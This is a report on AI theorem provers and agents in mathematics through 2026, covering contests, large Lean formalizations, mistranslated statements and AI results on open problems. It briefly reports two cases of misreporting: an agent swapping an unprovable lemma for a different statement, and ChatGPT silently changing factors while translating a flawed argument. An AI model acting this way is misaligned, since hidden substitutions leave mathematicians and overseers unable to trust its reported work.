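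Most of the problems are decades old, and their prose solutions are easy to find. The benchmark was released without formal proofs to limit leakage, but a model that has memorized the idea of a solution only needs to translate it into Lean, so new Putnam problems are a better test.

### The December 2025 Putnam

AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, attempted the Putnam on the day of the exam. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor sent the company each set of problems after that part of the exam had begun. The system proved eight of the twelve problems in Lean by the end of the exam and the other four in the following days.

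Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives the time and length of each proof. Problem A1 took 110 minutes and 652 lines, and A3 took 165 minutes and 1,333 lines. A2 took 185 minutes, five more than students get for the whole morning session, so the company seems to have counted any proof finished by the end of the day's exam, regardless of session. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, Zhao (2026) told Lean users that the company said it had checked the proofs with SafeVerify, a tool for detecting cheating in proofs.

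Twelve full solutions would be worth 120 points, and the best student scored 110. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven problems, all except A5, within nine hours. B1, a geometry problem about the center of a circle through three points, took it the longest. AxiomProver solved B1 without a separate geometry engine, which Seed-Prover and Aristotle had both needed at the IMO.

According to Deedy Das, Axiom Math's system was also one of four that solved all six problems at the 2026 IMO. AxiomProver has ranked first on Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, a collection of harder problems, with 264 solved.

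### What the errors in miniF2F did to the scores

A formal prover can get credit for solving a much easier problem than the one its developers think it solved. When Ospanov and colleagues corrected miniF2F, they found statements that omitted part of the original problem, added helpful assumptions, or covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. Others had a misplaced bracket or used the wrong function from Mathlib, which could make them impossible to prove.

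They produced two corrected versions. In the first, the formal statement matches the prose, but it may still include the answer. The second follows the wording of the original contest, so the prover also has to find the answer or pick it from the listed choices. They then tested five provers on the 244 test problems, with 32 attempts at each:

| Prover | Original | Corrected | Contest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
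| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover (7B) | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every score fell, but the ranking stayed the same, so the errors had exaggerated the provers' abilities without hiding the progress from one prover to the next. The largest drops were on 45 problems that the original had drastically simplified. On these, the first Goedel-Prover fell from 73 to 29 percent and its successor from 93 to 80 percent, so the newer model had relied much less on the simplifications.

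Thirteen of the original test problems were unprovable, so no valid score on that version could exceed 94.7 percent. Seed-Prover's 99.6 percent is possible only on a version in which nearly all of them had been fixed.

Leang and colleagues altered the miniF2F statements, for example by generalizing or rephrasing them, and every model they tested did worse on the altered problems. Some of the models may have overfit to the original versions, although generalizing a problem can also make it harder.

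### Is formal proof still necessary?

General language models had reached gold in July 2025 without Lean, and by July 2026 they were getting full marks. DeepSeekMath-V2, writing proofs in prose, had come close to full marks on the 2024 Putnam, while AlphaProof, working in Lean, had used far more computation to solve little more than half of an easier set. *Seed-Prover 1.5*, from ByteDance, argues that formal proving is still worthwhile, mainly because Lean lets a model practise on a huge scale with reliable feedback.

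The contest results show that models don't need Lean to find proofs. Olympiad problems are a poor test of whether people need Lean to trust those proofs, because the proofs are short and experts with a marking scheme are willing to read them. Achim and colleagues argue that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard as writing one.

For example, their own system, Aristotle, used "decreasing" for three different things in its informal work on IMO problem 4: sequences that fall at every step, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at some point. The argument depended on the difference, which a tired reader could easily have missed. Lean rejected the confused version, so Aristotle had to repair the argument before finishing the proof.

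Lean can't detect a mistranslated theorem, and an AI judge may not either. When Ospanov and colleagues tested a translator called Herald on miniF2F, an AI judge approved 97.5 percent of its formal statements, but human experts approved only 62.7 percent. The best translator and prover they tested, used together, produced a valid proof of the right problem for 49 percent of the original test set and 70 percent of the corrected one. A person still has to read the formal statement, but for a contest problem it is usually only a few lines long, while AxiomProver's proof of A3 is 1,333 lines long.

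Formal proof therefore seems unnecessary for a contest solution that an expert can check in an hour. It is much more valuable when proofs are very long or when AI systems write them faster than people can read them. This matters for the compression argument because checking time could otherwise limit the pace of progress.

Developers no longer have to choose between prose and Lean, since Seed-Prover and Aristotle both reason in prose to find lemmas and use Lean to check them. Seed-Prover 1.5's prose prover also helped train the model that writes Lean outlines. Training penalized any outline in which the prose prover marked a lemma as false, because this check took less computation than disproving the lemma in Lean. A mistaken verdict could make the training less effective, but it couldn't put a false step into a finished proof.

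General-purpose AI agents have also begun to write Lean. *The Three Horsemen* (2025), a draft report from G-Research, describes simple set-ups of such agents, the best of which proved 213 PutnamBench problems. That was far fewer than the specialized systems of the time had proved, but more than twice as many as the best open prover had managed that summer.

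## Formalizing research mathematics, from volunteer projects to automated agents

Formal provers had nearly mastered the Putnam by the end of 2025, but the proofs that mathematicians most need to check are in research papers. Formalizing a paper usually means rewriting an existing proof until Lean accepts every step. For a major theorem, this has taken volunteers months or years, but in 2026 AI agents began to do it in days.

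### Why papers are harder than contest problems

Contest problems mostly use concepts that Mathlib already has, but research papers often use ones it lacks. *Aria* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem in algebra about Cohen–Macaulay modules. The system found no definition of these modules in Mathlib. Defining them requires the "depth" of a module, which was also missing, but depth is defined using regular sequences, which Mathlib did have. Aria works down through such dependencies until it reaches concepts in the library, then writes the missing definitions from the bottom up.

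Papers also leave steps to the reader. Maryna Viazovska's 2016 solution to the sphere packing problem in eight dimensions uses integrals between points in the complex plane without specifying the path, because the choice doesn't affect the answer. But a Lean definition has to specify one, as Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. Mathlib's theorem for changing paths covered only rectangles, so they rewrote the integrals along horizontal and vertical lines.

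A paper also relies on results from other papers, and a formal proof needs those results too. Some authors even assume results that are "known to the experts", as Kevin Buzzard puts it in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena.

All this makes the work slow. When Tao (2023) formalized part of one of his own papers as a newcomer to Lean, each line of the proof took him about an hour.

### What people achieved without automation

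The Liquid Tensor Experiment began because Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, wasn't sure that one of his proofs was correct. He described it to Quanta Magazine (2021) as "some very convoluted thing with many moving parts". In December 2020 he challenged Lean users to check it, and they finished in July 2022. *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2023) lists Scholze, eleven other collaborators and "many others". Ben Toner counted 90,967 lines of Lean and 3,400 lemmas in the finished project.

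The next well-known project was much quicker. In November 2023, Tao and three coauthors proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. It states that if a set of strings of 0s and 1s grows little when one adds its elements in pairs, then a limited number of shifted copies of a single subspace can cover the set. Tao and a group of volunteers formalized the proof in about three weeks, partly because it was short and fairly elementary. According to *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, the project's description, contributors later formalized several consequences and a stronger version.

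The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, used Lean to coordinate new research. Its participants determined which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x·y = y·x, imply which others, about 22 million questions in all. Anyone could contribute, because software checked each submission. The participants used human and automated proofs and finished in about seven months. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 authors.

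Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem, which began in 2024, was the most ambitious. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard received £1 million for five years but promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

### How a blueprint divides the work

These projects relied on blueprints. A blueprint is a detailed version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language, divided into definitions and lemmas, each linked to its Lean counterpart. Software draws the blueprint as a graph, and according to kirancodes.me, the colors show the progress on each item.

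The sphere packing project shows how this works. Its goal is to prove that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of eight-dimensional space than one called the E₈ packing, which fills π⁴/384 of it, or about 25 percent. One part of the proof is a general theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Take a smooth function f that dies away quickly at large distances and meets three conditions:

- f is not zero everywhere.
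- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at least distance 1 from the center.
- The Fourier transform of f, written f̂, is never negative.

Then no packing can fill a larger share of space than

f(0)/f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius ½).

The other part is Viazovska's "magic" function, which meets the conditions and makes this limit exactly π⁴/384. One volunteer can prove the Cohn–Elkies theorem without knowing how to construct the magic function, and another can check that the function meets the second condition without knowing why the limit holds. Each of these tasks splits into smaller ones.

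Tao found it remarkable that people who understand the whole proof can write the blueprint without knowing much Lean, while Lean experts can prove a lemma without understanding the whole proof. But he expected that writing the blueprint for a large project would take a significant group of people working alongside the formalizers.

### Gauss and the first automated projects

The prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, and its strong form also limits the error. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who helped lead a human project on the theorem, describes how software engineers worked through the goals slowly in a few spare weekend hours. Participants at a workshop then completed a batch of them in five eight-hour days.

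In September 2025, the start-up Math, Inc. released a formal proof of the strong version, written mostly by its AI agent, Gauss. The code has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. The company says the work took a few weeks, with people suggesting strategies and reviewing key lemmas. Poiroux (2025) asked Lean users for comments in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. One congratulated the company, and another remarked on the "monster proof bodies", very long proofs that are hard to maintain.

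Sphere packing was a bigger test for Gauss. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, had started the project in February 2024. By the time Gauss took over, their team had written the blueprint, the main definitions and about 20,000 lines of Lean. According to Hariharan and colleagues, Gauss then finished the proof in five days and brought the total to 80,000 lines, later cut to 60,000. Math, Inc. (2026) reports that the human team had estimated it would need six more months to finish.

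For the 24-dimensional case, Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the published paper. Gauss searched the literature itself and finished the formalization in two weeks, although it could presumably build on the code for dimension 8. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* gives its length as about 120,000 lines of code. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives over 200,000, but by Math, Inc.'s figures that is roughly the total for both dimensions.

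The human team wasn't expecting this. Math, Inc. had contributed some small pieces in late 2025 and then stopped communicating, as the team recalls in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*. When the finished proof arrived, the team checked it and found that Gauss hadn't changed any definitions, added axioms or exploited Lean's programming features to fake a proof.

Hariharan and colleagues found that the code contained proofs hundreds of lines long, repeated arguments, special cases of theorems already in Mathlib, and a separate proof that 4 = 2 + 2. They also report that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up. Loeffler (2026), in *Formalizing modular forms*, judged the code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)" and noted that it included a general theorem about modular forms, which the sphere packing proof didn't strictly need. By October, Avigad, Buzzard and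 colleagues (2026) were reporting in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the team had found it better to throw the code away and do the work properly, "still with ample help from AI".

### Whole theories in a few weeks

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13.4 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents wrote it, using about six billion output tokens.

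The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped build (DAPLab, 2026). They used its central feature, a graph of Lean statements, to decide what to prove next. The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up checking, and describes each statement in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it.

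People contributed little directly to this run. One researcher wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sent occasional instructions, such as which major result to finish soon. But the proof built on earlier human work, including Mathlib, Buzzard's project and the flt-regular project, according to Anthropic. Claude's own argument covers only prime exponents from 17 up, and the earlier work covers the smaller ones.

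Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a later, larger project: a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. They found 34 notable places where the proof had to depart from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses an alternative route for that theorem.

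Axiom has also formalized all of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines (*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*). Anthropic reports a project with a smaller budget, in which agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

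### When Lean proves the wrong theorem

AlphaProof could learn even from mistranslated problems, but a mistranslation that Lean can't detect can make a formal proof useless for confirming a published theorem.

Subtraction is a simple example. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, so Lean has to give 2 − 3 some other value, and that value is 0. Now suppose someone conjectures that n² − 10n is never negative. This is false, since n = 1 gives −9. But Lean accepts the following:

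```lean
theorem never_negative (n : ℕ) : n ^ 2 - 10 * n ≥ 0 := by
  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

The symbol ℕ makes n a natural number, so the subtraction can't go below 0, and the proof needs only the fact that every natural number is at least 0. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the integers, restores the intended meaning, but the statement is then false and can't be proved.

A post on Buzzard's Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example that fails in the opposite direction. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because a, b and c can all be 0. Someone would soon notice the mistake, since the statement can't be proved. A mistranslation that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without anyone noticing the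 error.

Impossible assumptions are a common cause. If a statement assumes that 0 = 1, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the formalization of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment pointing in every direction. One statement assumed that a collection of thin tubes exactly filled a plank, which is impossible, so an agent could prove it without doing any of the intended mathematics. The same agent, Claude Fable 5.1, noticed the error, which earlier reviewers had missed. On another occasion, an agent that couldn't prove a lemma replaced it with a stronger, unprovable statement, and a mathematician caught the change.

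The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it is only one line long, and Comparator confirmed that it matches Mathlib's version. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) found that the intermediate results don't always match the cited papers, and that some apply only to the particular curves the proof needs. This matters to anyone who hopes to use those results for something else, but it doesn't weaken the proof of the final theorem.

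Other theorems take far more code just to state. According to Xena, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked their definitions. He considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a mistake had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that accidentally covered extra groups could make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof wouldn't reveal the error.

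In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results. Xena counts about 38 results for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that the code did, but a reader could easily assume so.

### How often translations are wrong

Wang and colleagues check translations by splitting each theorem into its assumptions and conclusions. A language model then compares each part with the Lean version, using Mathlib's definitions of the terms. On ProofNet, a set of textbook statements, 91.6 percent of Aria's translations compiled and 68.5 percent also passed this comparison, so about a quarter of those that compiled were judged wrong. On a set of research conjectures, Aria scored 42.9 percent and every other system scored zero.

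*Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need a judge. The test replaces a theorem in an existing Lean project with the model's version and checks whether every later theorem that depends on it still compiles. Suppose a model should state that a + b = b + a but writes a + b = a + b. Its version compiles, but a later proof that needs to swap a and b will fail.

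| Model | Compiles | Later theorems also compile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.7% | 36.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B) | 74.6% | 31.0% |

More than half the theorems that compiled failed this test. The true error rate may be lower, because a correct theorem written in a slightly different form could also break a later proof. The models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

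Automated judges can miss serious mistakes in large libraries. Asher and colleagues describe Meta's release of Atlas, a library of more than 45,000 definitions and theorems that thousands of agents had translated from whole textbooks. Within hours, experts found theorems that assumed what they were supposed to prove. An AI judge had given one empty statement 5 out of 5. The number of declarations is therefore a poor measure of how much of a textbook an agent has formalized.

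Reading all the code instead would take people too long. Asher and colleagues calculate that an engineer reading 10,000 lines a day would need two months for the 650,000 lines of the Kakeya project. At that rate, Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take almost four years to read, and Axiom's classification about twelve. They recommend that people concentrate on definitions and main theorems, which are a small part of the code. At the same rate, the 5,600 lines behind the statement of the classification would take less than a day to read, although checking them properly would surely take longer.

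### How much faster are the agents?

The times below are for the final run or stage of each automated project. They leave out the time spent developing the agents.

| Project | Time | Lines of Lean | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Tensor Experiment (people) | 19 months | 91,000 | Mathlib and a written proof |
| Strong prime number theorem (Gauss) | A few weeks | 25,000 | Outlines and guidance from people |
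| Sphere packing, dimension 8 (Gauss) | 5 days | 60,000 added | Blueprint and 20,000 lines |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 (Gauss) | 2 weeks | About 120,000 | The paper and probably the dimension-8 code |
| Kakeya, final stage (mainly Claude) | 12 days | Up to 288,000 new | Most definitions and main statements |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Claude) | 11 days | 13.4 million | Mathlib and two earlier projects |
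| Finite simple groups (Axiom) | 24 days | 43.1 million | A blueprint and hundreds of papers |

The Liquid Tensor team averaged about 155 lines a day, while Claude wrote about 1.2 million a day for Fermat's Last Theorem, nearly 8,000 times as many. This ratio means very little because the theorems are different and good formalizers try to write fewer lines, since each line takes time to compile and maintain. Claude's proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on a machine with 96 processor cores.

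Sphere packing in dimension 8 allows a fairer comparison, because the times for people and Gauss cover the same remaining work. Gauss took five days to do what was estimated to take people six months, a speed-up of about 36 times. This speed-up applies only to getting a proof that Lean accepts. The team also wanted a readable library that others could build on, and for that purpose it ended up discarding Gauss's code.

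Buzzard's five-year project on Fermat's Last Theorem promised different things from what Anthropic's 11-day run produced, so the two durations aren't directly comparable. He is adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and writing a guide that lets people explore a more modern proof, and neither is finished. He also wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million, but Anthropic hasn't said what the run cost.

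The times for automated formalization also leave out the human work behind Mathlib. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022) reports 275 contributors and 99,058 theorems in September 2022, and the library has grown a great deal since. Its maintainers review new code before accepting it and choose definitions general enough for others to use.

It is still unclear how much of the new code people will reuse. In Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard said that such AI-written proofs were "now robust enough to be built upon". Six weeks later, he and his coauthors wrote that this particular proof "probably has little ongoing value". The two statements are compatible if he meant that agents can build on their own earlier work, while mathematicians have little reason to import the result. Avigad and colleagues argue that when nobody doubts a theorem, a formal proof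 is valuable only for what people can do with it afterwards.

The Lean FRO is helping to develop Tau Ceti, a library meant to make AI-written code reusable. AI agents write and maintain all of it, following plans that people direct and review. The library already includes Axiom's statement of the classification, with its 5,600 lines of definitions.

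## Late 2025 to December 2026: from contest problems to open problems

Contest problems have solutions already known to their setters, but nobody knows how long a proof of an open problem would be, or whether the statement is true. By autumn 2025, AI systems had solved hardly any open problems. By the end of 2026, one had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

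### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and left many questions unanswered. Some are deep, and others may be easy but few people have tried them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Erdős's problems on a website. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

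That month, an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found them in existing papers. Bloom objected that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and the executive deleted the post.

The finds were still useful because Erdős's questions and the papers that answer them are scattered across many sources. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who describe the work in the GPT-5 paper, also used the model to find partial progress on ten other problems and to correct a misprint in another.

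On problem 848, GPT-5 contributed an idea of its own. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers up to N in which ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1 for every a and b. The numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25 have this property, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25. Erdős asked whether any such set could be larger. Sawhney and Sellke settled the question by combining GPT-5's idea with suggestions that three people had already posted on the website.

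Problem 728 needed less human help. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution known. Kevin Barreto gave Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean prover, an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro and announced a proof on January 4, 2026. Two days later, Aristotle produced the final proof using another answer from GPT-5.2 Pro.

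The problem is about when one product of factorials divides another. In the case the proof uses, this reduces to how large k can be if C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, m = 3 and k = 2 work because 10 divides 20. The proof shows that for any constant c > 0, there are infinitely many m for which k can be about c log m.

It does this one prime at a time, using a 19th-century theorem by Ernst Kummer. The number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. In binary, 3 is 11, and 11 + 11 = 110 involves two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice. A counting argument then shows that some values of m produce enough carries for all the relevant primes at once. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the problem as open but minor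 and solvable with known techniques, which is consistent with Erdős himself having used similar methods. Problem 397, which AI also solved that January, turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's IMO team.

Terence Tao keeps a public record of what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives two counts for each kind of contribution, and these are the lower ones:

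| Contribution | Count |
|---|---|
| AI with little human help, no comparable result known | 57 |
| AI with little human help, comparable result found afterwards | 24 |
| AI with little human help, building on results known beforehand | 37 |
| Collaboration between people and AI | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |

The entries show how often a result that looks new turns out not to be. People later found comparable work for 24 of the 81 contributions in the first two rows, or about three in ten, and further searching can only raise that share. The entries vary too much in kind to be treated as a count of solved problems.

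Google DeepMind took a more systematic approach, using Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in prose, to attempt 700 of the problems. According to the survey, Aletheia resolved 13, eight by finding solutions in the literature and five with proofs that seemed new. Liu credits it with only four autonomous solutions. By either count, it found new solutions to fewer than 1% of the problems it attempted, which roughly matches Joseph Myers's 2024 guess that a search through a thousand simple open problems would turn up a few easy ones.

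### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten questions designed so that models couldn't look up existing proofs. Each question was a lemma that had come up in the mathematicians' own current research. They had already proved all ten, so everyone knew that proofs existed, but they had never made the questions public, and they kept the answers encrypted for a short time while others tried.

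According to Liu, experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions to be correct, and a majority of the assessors accepted six of Aletheia's, though the experts disagreed about one of them. OpenAI's staff gave their model some help, for instance by asking it to expand a proof after an expert commented, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. Aletheia worked without such help.

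Each lemma was part of a larger argument that mathematicians had already planned, so First Proof is a good measure of AI as an assistant. In July 2024, Kim Morrison had expected this use to come first, and it arrived about a year and a half later.

### Famous conjectures fall to counterexamples

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős that among n points in the plane, at most n^(1 + o(1)) pairs can be exactly one unit apart, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The model used number fields, a tool of algebraic number theory, to construct sets of points with more such pairs. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and Liu reports that many people consider it worthy of a top journal because the method is so novel. Days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

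In July, the same month AI systems earned full marks at the IMO, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture said that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches small regions, is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

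Alpöge's counterexample is a map of degree 7 in three variables that sends two different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. It was hard to find but takes only some algebra to check, and others verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. It settles the question in every dimension from three up. Liu notes that experts care mostly about dimension two, which is still open.

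The same was true of Hadamard matrices, square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. In August, Alpöge and two colleagues used Claude to find them for all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known, and anyone with a laptop can check the results. The smallest of these sizes, 668, had been the first open case since 2005.

These problems suit AI unusually well because a program can try a great many candidates and only one has to work. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) also lists many conjectures that people reported proving with AI, including problems from functional analysis that had been open since the 1980s. Its table depends on what people chose to report, so it gives little information about how often the models failed.

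### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed, according to the equations, becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow can blow up.

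*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the computation. On September 1, the company heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems and set its agents to work on all the open ones. They had a proof of blow-up about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The Lean proof has about 230,000 lines. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), put the number of agents at 10,000 and the cost at millions of dollars.

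The 88 hours don't include the years of human work that came before. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to design an external force that drives a fluid to blow up. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University then spent almost a year extending it, with heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and on August 15 had a breakthrough on some simpler equations. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about this work. He also asked whether the company's model had been trained on his Codex sessions, and says he didn't get an answer.

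The force also matters because most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without a contrived push from outside. But the official statement of the prize problem, written in 2000, allows a force as an option. "The Clay problem is settled," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, "but the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not." Three other mathematicians had just proved that OpenAI's method could not work without the force.

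A different method did. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up for the unforced equations, again with a great deal of help from AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one of those that experts had expected to work:

1. Use a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, and so heads towards a blow-up.
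2. Prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one.

The proof comes with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. Liu notes that the numerical part had not yet been released. The September result answers the forced version of the prize question, while the November proof answers the question that most specialists were asking.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

OpenAI published both a Lean proof of its September result and a paper in ordinary prose. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper.

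They give a simple example of how Lean can accept the translation of a wrong argument. Suppose someone tries to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 by claiming that it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance is not evidence that the original argument was valid.

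Something similar happened in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem is weaker. It needs derivatives up to order m + 5 because it reaches its bound through a different infinite sum. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the final theorem and take no position on whether the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper needs the same refereeing as any other.

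This is the reverse of the danger described earlier, in which Lean checks a valid proof of the wrong theorem. It doesn't matter to readers who only need to know that the theorem is true, but it does to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma, since nobody may have checked the version in the paper. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) make a related distinction between an answer and a solution. In their view, OpenAI's Lean proof made the answer certain, but a solution would also have to give mathematicians ideas they can understand and use.

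### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems (later reports say 377). The company said that a single agent had produced almost all of them, each from one prompt. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Navier–Stokes effort a month before had used far more.

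OpenAI also disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, which companies rarely do. Liu puts the number at about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Disclosing this partly addresses the concern that developers announce only their successes, though that rate still depends on which problems OpenAI chose.

Some of the results are major. One shows that in four dimensions, Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment in every direction, must have full dimension. Another is a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the theorem that Alpöge and Claude proved the following month.

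Liu reports that about half the manuscripts were unverified when they came out, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a program in which one AI agent looks for errors in a proof and another confirms them, found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined, though a mistake in a proof doesn't always make the theorem false. For the results with Lean code, the main risk was that the code sometimes proves less than the paper's headline theorem, as Kevin Buzzard had pointed out.

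### Logic, matrices and quantum fields

The next group of results came on October 26. One of them refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard the 3-SAT problem is for any computer. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "x or y or not z". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Faster algorithms than trying them all were known, but under the hypothesis, the time any algorithm takes must grow at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero.

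OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) reports that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and says that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

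The result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, which asks whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose time is bounded by a fixed power of n. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, for example, would not meet that bound. For 10,000 variables, it would cut the exponent from 10,000 to 100, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still be far beyond any computer. The result damaged theory more than it helped software, because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments lost their support.

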